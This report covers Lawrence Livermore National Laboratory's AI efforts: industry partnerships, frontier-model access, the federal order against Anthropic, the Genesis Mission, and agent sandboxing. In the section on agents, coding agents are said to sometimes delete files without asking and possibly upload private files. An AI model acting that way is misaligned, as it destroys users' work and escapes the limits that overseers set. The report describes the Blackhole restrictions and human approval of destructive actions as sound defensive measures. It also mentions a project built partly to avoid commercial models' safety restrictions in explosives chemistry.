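|---|---|---|
| Aerotech | Precision motion equipment | Existing project |
| AMD | Processors | Existing project on the El Capitan supercomputer |
| Cerebras | AI hardware | Existing project |
| Google | AI and cloud computing | New memorandum of understanding |
| HPE | Supercomputers | Existing project on El Capitan |
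| IBM | Computing | New memorandum of understanding |
| SambaNova | AI hardware | Existing project |

Five of the seven were therefore already working with Livermore, so at its launch AI3 was mostly a new name for existing partnerships. *LLNL establishes AI Innovation Incubator to advance artificial intelligence for applied science* (Hall, 2021) also reports a new memorandum with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which is missing from the laboratory's list of seven. The three memoranda were meant to lead to discussions and future collaborations, so they did not commit anyone to a particular project.

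Spears was its first director. The rest of the leadership team were Brase, Goldman, Schneider and Brian Van Essen, who led the laboratory's informatics group. They planned to spend the following three years expanding the collaborations, publishing datasets and benchmarks, and handing some projects over to the laboratory's programmes.

### What the partnerships produced

The best-documented result comes from the work with AMD, whose chips power El Capitan. In a project called ElMerFold, Livermore, AMD and Columbia University used the whole machine to predict the three-dimensional structures of more than 41 million proteins. They sustained 2,400 structures per second on 43,200 AMD processors, a rate at which the full set would take less than five hours. Livermore describes ElMerFold as the largest and fastest run of its kind, and as the first AI application to run at scale on El Capitan.

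ElMerFold demonstrated that a computer built mainly for weapons simulations could also run a very large AI workload. It set a record for speed and scale, but a biologist would still have to check any important prediction by experiment. It is unclear how much AI3 contributed. The original partnership with AMD and HPE, which LLNL placed under AI3 in 2021, was meant to find new fusion designs. That work continues in the IceCap project, but LLNL's 2026 strategy does not report a NIF shot based on an IceCap design.

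Van Essen's later work also suggests what the laboratory wanted from AMD. Van Essen leads FLASK, an LDRD project to build an AI model that proposes new molecules, particularly explosives, and ways to make them. The team trains some models from scratch and retrains others that are openly available. According to LLNL, existing models aren't good enough at this kind of chemistry, and their safety restrictions block some uses that the laboratory considers essential. The FLASK team has also helped improve AMD's AI software, and in 2025 LLNL made improving that software one of its three main science and technology goals. The partnership has practical benefits for both sides, since AMD gets help with its software and Livermore can make better use of the computer it bought.

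### From Spears to Bremer

Spears was a design physicist in the weapons directorate when he spoke at the DSI's first workshop in 2018. He became deputy for fusion modelling at NIF and guided the programme's simulation work through the first ignition shot, according to *Brian Spears*, a biography from MICDE, a computational science institute at the University of Michigan. Livermore had also made cognitive simulation a laboratory-wide initiative. As head of AI3 from 2021, and later of all the laboratory's AI efforts, Spears was responsible for deciding how Livermore should develop AI for national security.

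Spears has since become technical director of the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's AI programme. *Brian Spears*, a 2026 biography from the Krell Institute, describes his leadership of Livermore's AI strategy as a previous job. Bremer, one of the DSI's first council members, has taken over AI3. Slides from 2025 give Bremer's title as deputy director, and *A National Security AI Platform* (Bremer, 2026) shows that it was director by February 2026. It is unclear whether Bremer also took over responsibility for the laboratory's wider AI strategy.

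### Who sets the strategy

LLNL states that it coordinates its AI work through the DSI and AI3, and the two have always had close ties. Brase helped found the DSI and joined AI3's first leadership team, as did Goldman and Schneider. AI3 could offer new projects to the DSI's students and staff, and the DSI could supply AI3 with people.

But their official roles also overlap. LLNL describes the DSI as the central hub for all data science at the laboratory, including AI. It announced AI3 as the infrastructure for the laboratory's internal and external AI activities. A researcher with a new idea for machine learning could reasonably have gone to either. In practice, researchers would go to the DSI for a statistician or an intern, and to AI3 for a company's hardware or engineers.

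The DSI and AI3 seem to divide the work usefully, but neither appears to set the laboratory's overall priorities. For fiscal year 2027, the senior leadership team chose AI as one of three areas to emphasise in LDRD, alongside fusion and advanced materials. In the strategy that explains this choice, LLNL lists the DSI among 16 institutes and centres but omits AI3. It refers to the cognitive simulation initiative in the past tense, and says that AI is "not technically a Core Competency", its term for the seven fields around which it organises its science. It explains that AI is part of everything the laboratory does. That may be true, but it also means that no single organisation is responsible for all of the laboratory's AI work.

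The laboratory has since begun to assign some AI work elsewhere. In February 2026, it advertised for an AI operations lead to introduce AI into administration, safety analysis and other routine work across the laboratory. LLNL's *AI Operations Lead* (2026) places the job in the Engineering directorate, supporting the laboratory director's office, and mentions neither the DSI nor AI3. The duties include giving staff secure access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, usually built by private companies.

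## Adopting frontier models from outside companies

By 2025 Livermore was giving its staff AI models that outside companies had designed and trained. AI3's first partners had mostly supplied hardware, but OpenAI and Anthropic supplied large language models. These are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and computer code to predict the next piece of text. Further training enables them to follow instructions, so the same model can summarise a report, write a program or suggest why an instrument has failed. Unlike the networks used in cognitive simulation, a language model doesn't need a new set of simulations for each kind of question, but it has little information about Livermore's own experiments unless someone supplies it.

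The laboratory also has less control over these models. It usually can't inspect the training data, and the supplier can change a model or withdraw it. How staff can use a model depends heavily on where it runs, because they have to send every question to the computer running it, which often belongs to the supplier. Classified work can't leave classified networks, and some unclassified information, such as export-controlled designs, also needs special protection. A cloud service that handles the most sensitive unclassified data needs a government security approval called FedRAMP High.

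### OpenAI's models on Venado

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) lists aims ranging from treating disease to protecting the power grid. For nuclear security work, the company promised to review each use carefully and have its researchers with security clearances advise the labs.

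Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later that year. By the end of August, the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The planned work included studying how plutonium ages and making sure safeguards against biological threats work. Los Alamos also reported that the national laboratories were using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, but it gave no measured results from any of them.

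It is unclear how much Livermore has used Venado. The slides *LLamaMe (LLM) API and RAGged LLaMa* (Venezuela, October 2025) list it among the sources of models for a Livermore document-search tool, but with an asterisk that the two Livermore services beside it don't have. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) again describes Venado as a shared resource and gives no figures for its use. In the memorandum it announces, signed that December, OpenAI and the department set up a way to exchange information and left specific projects to later agreements.

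### Training the staff

Livermore launched a training campaign called aiEDGE (AI Education for Development, Growth, and Excellence) in late fiscal year 2024. Its largest event was in March 2025, when more than 3,200 employees attended demonstrations and tried out AI models in smaller sessions, according to LLNL's annual report for fiscal year 2025. That was over a third of the laboratory's roughly 8,800 full-time employees. Anthropic describes the event as a chance for staff to experience its Claude models, while the laboratory refers to AI models in general. Neither reports whether the training changed how well or how quickly people worked.

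LLNL reports that nearly all employees were using LivChat, the laboratory's own chat service, by the end of the fiscal year. It does not report how often they used LivChat or for what purpose.

The annual report also credits a wider efficiency programme with saving staff one million hours in fiscal year 2025, or about 114 hours per full-time employee. LLNL attributes the hours to process improvements and gives no separate figure for AI. It made more than 40 of these improvements that year, in areas such as travel, shipping and hiring. One saving, of about 5,300 staff hours a year at the Superblock, Livermore's plutonium facility, came from a review of which Department of Energy requirements the laboratory could safely drop.

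Staff at the Superblock are also using AI to link the facility's 1,400-page safety analysis to related data, which should make the analysis easier to track and update. A change to one piece of equipment can affect assumptions elsewhere in the analysis, and finding all of those assumptions by hand is slow. But if the software misses one, the analysis could contain an error that nobody notices. LLNL describes the expected benefits but doesn't say how often the system makes mistakes.

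### Searching NIF's problem logs

NIF's managers proposed a different use in an October 2024 white paper. The laser's operators had recorded more than 98,000 problems over 22 years, with their symptoms, causes and repairs. By June 2025, Livermore and Amazon Web Services had completed the first phase of a system for searching these logs, according to *Lawrence Livermore and Amazon Integrate AI at NIF* (2025).

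The system uses semantic search, which looks for similar meanings instead of matching words. A neural network turns each log into a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In an example with short, invented lists, an operator searches for "beam wanders after warm-up", which becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0). An old log reading "pointing drifts as mount heats" becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), and another, "beam warm-up checklist missing", becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.96 for the first log and 0.36 for the second. A keyword search would have ranked the second log higher, because it contains "beam" and "warm-up".

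Amazon's tools also include a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation. It finds the most relevant logs and adds them to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. This gives the model information about NIF without retraining it. The answer can still be wrong because two faults with the same symptoms may have different causes. An engineer therefore has to check the answer against the equipment.

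The laboratory expects the system to help operators resolve faults faster and keep NIF running into the 2040s. It has not published repair times from before and after the change, or said which network the system runs on. One fairly easy test would be to hide the causes recorded in the newest logs and count how often the search finds an older problem with the same cause.

### Claude for the whole laboratory

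In July 2025, Anthropic announced it was extending Claude for Enterprise, its chatbot service for large organisations, to about 10,000 people at Livermore. That number is larger than the laboratory's full-time workforce, so the total probably includes students, contractors or part-time staff. Anthropic said Claude could take in hundreds of documents or more than 100,000 lines of code at once. The service included audit logs and limits on what each user could access.

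Anthropic listed uses in fusion research, 3D printing, biology, programming and emergency response, where Claude would help analyse data on releases of radioactive, chemical or biological material. It called an earlier pilot at Livermore successful but published no results from it, and it did not describe any specific research that Claude had helped to finish.

The announcement also mentioned collaboration "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects." However, FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reports that Anthropic's FedRAMP High service was awaiting approval at the time. Livermore's staff therefore couldn't yet use Claude on unclassified data that required that level of protection, and the service would not cover classified data even after approval. Claude reached more people at Livermore than the model on Venado was likely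 to, but they could use it only for less sensitive work.

### Choosing a model by the data

Livermore used models from more than one supplier. In April 2025, Livermore Computing, which runs the laboratory's supercomputers, made a service called LLamaMe available on all three of its networks, including the classified one. LLamaMe runs open-weight models, whose developers let others download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Staff can use commercial models through LivChat or the service behind it, LivAI, which also lets their programs send questions to a model. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) reports that these commercial models have FedRAMP High approval.

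LLNL sets out the choices in a guide for users:

| Route | Models | Data allowed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LivAI | Commercial models, such as OpenAI's | Controlled unclassified information, but no personal or classified data | $500 per user per year, unless a project gets more |
| LLamaMe | Open-weight models, such as Llama and Mistral | Up to the classification of the network | 20 requests a minute by default |
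| Running a model oneself | Any model approved for use at LLNL | Depends on the approval and the machine | The user handles security and maintenance |

A researcher with classified data can therefore use LLamaMe but not LivAI. In October 2025, the classified version ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and could handle 110,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. That is roughly 80,000 words, or about a seventh of the length of the Superblock's safety analysis at 400 words per page. Longer documents need retrieval, as at NIF. The version on the middle network, for restricted but unclassified work, had only 8 billion parameters and a limit of 4,000 tokens. Venezuela reported plans to add a larger open-weight model from OpenAI to all three networks.

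The laboratory's guide tells staff to treat a downloaded model like any other software, because files in some formats can run hidden code when opened. Staff must also check the model's licence, training data and country of origin. The Department of Energy bans the use of all products from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including its open-weight models, on department equipment. Running a model locally removes the risk that a supplier will cut off access, but the government can still forbid the model's use.

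### The order to stop using Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that it was unclear who would be accountable for their decisions. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes and argued that existing law restricted the disputed uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, according to *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (Michigan Public, 2026).

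Trump's order could affect Livermore because it applied to the Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratory. Hegseth separately declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told the military's contractors to stop doing business with it. That could also affect Livermore, which is run by a contractor and has done research for the Pentagon. Buntz found that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude, even to summarise papers or fix code. The deadline was also unclear. Buntz describes a six-month phase-out for military users, while *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) describes one for agencies in general.

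Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* named Livermore among the places where the order could disrupt work. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, ended its government-wide agreement with Anthropic. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology." NNSA had been working with Anthropic since August 2025 on a tool to detect attempts to misuse AI for nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026) reported that the Justice Department, in a March court filing, called Anthropic's terms of service unacceptable on national security grounds.

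Neither Livermore nor the department appears to have announced the outcome of the review for the laboratory, so it is not publicly known whether staff there lost, kept or regained access to Claude. Later evidence is inconclusive. LLNL's undated *Bulletin 608* offers staff Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but connects it through LivAI or LLamaMe to unnamed models. These may not include Claude, since Claude Code can work with other companies' models. Anthropic also joined an industry panel at a Department of Energy training event that Livermore staff attended in July 2026. LLNL (2026) mentions people using OpenAI's Codex at the event but does not discuss Livermore's access to Claude.

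### The Genesis Mission

By then, the Department of Energy had begun a much larger AI programme, the Genesis Mission, with Livermore staff in senior roles. The White House launched it in November 2025, and the department announced it on December 5. The programme aims to combine the data, supercomputers and expertise of the department's 17 national laboratories with those of universities and companies. According to *The Genesis Mission* (Spears, 2026), the goal is to double the productivity of American research and development. Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that monitors Livermore, notes that the president's order compares the programme to the Manhattan Project.

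Darío Gil, the department's undersecretary for science, directs the programme. Livermore's Brian Spears is its technical director, with Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory as deputy. LLNL (2026) lists other technical leaders for models, data, infrastructure and partnerships. One of the two data leads is Ana Kupresanin, an early member of the DSI's council, who is listed under Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

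In July 2026, the department selected 278 projects for the first phase. Livermore is involved in about a tenth of them, leading ten and contributing to 19 others. Lawrence Berkeley leads 13, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI-focused Genesis Mission* (2026) calls the selections awards, but the department's press release, reprinted in The Quantum Insider's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), says the projects were selected for award negotiations.

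Three of Livermore's ten projects concern lasers and fusion. They will simulate a laser-driven particle accelerator, develop AI agents for laser experiments, and improve 3D printing of fusion targets. Two others analyse data from particle detectors and from the Rubin Observatory, a telescope in Chile. The remaining five cover defects in materials for future computers, weather and climate modelling, proteins that bind metals, superconducting quantum devices, and the performance of scientific software on supercomputers. Most of these projects resemble Livermore's earlier specialised models more than a general-purpose chatbot.

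### AI agents and human checks

The project on laser experiments will use agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A language model receives a task and a list of tools, then writes an instruction to use one, for example to run a program or open a file. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. Livermore's project covers connections between facilities in LaserNetUS, a national network of high-intensity lasers, and portable instruments for measuring laser beams.

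The laboratory lets staff use agents to write code on its supercomputers. These agents sometimes delete files without asking, and they could upload private files to the internet. Livermore Computing therefore built Blackhole, software that restricts an agent to approved folders and web addresses. By default, the agent can reach only LivAI and LLamaMe, and a security officer must approve any other address. The laboratory also advises giving an agent read-only access to other tools unless it needs more, and requiring a person to approve destructive actions. These limits don't prevent errors in an agent's code or scientific conclusions.

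The laboratory's most detailed public example of a scientific task for agents comes from the training event in July 2026. Nearly 100 people took part at Livermore, and most worked on a problem from the DSI, which was to build agents that could inspect X-ray scans of 3D-printed lattices for bent, broken, missing or unusually thin struts. Their workflows could convert the scans into a usable format, separate the material from the background and reconstruct the network of struts. Participants could then compare the result with the known structure, which is a stronger check than asking the agent to judge its own answer.

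The choice of score matters in such a comparison. In an invented example, a lattice has 1,000 struts, 20 of them defective. An agent flags 30 struts, 15 of which are defective. It has found 75% of the defects, but half its warnings are false alarms. Its accuracy is 98%, because it classified 980 struts correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would also score 98%. An engineer would need to know how many defects the agent missed and how many sound struts it flagged.

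LLNL reports no scores from the event. Magi Yassa, a materials researcher who attended, said that similar tools could help sort the more than 1,000 microscope images her team had produced in one project and narrow down which ones a person needed to inspect more closely.
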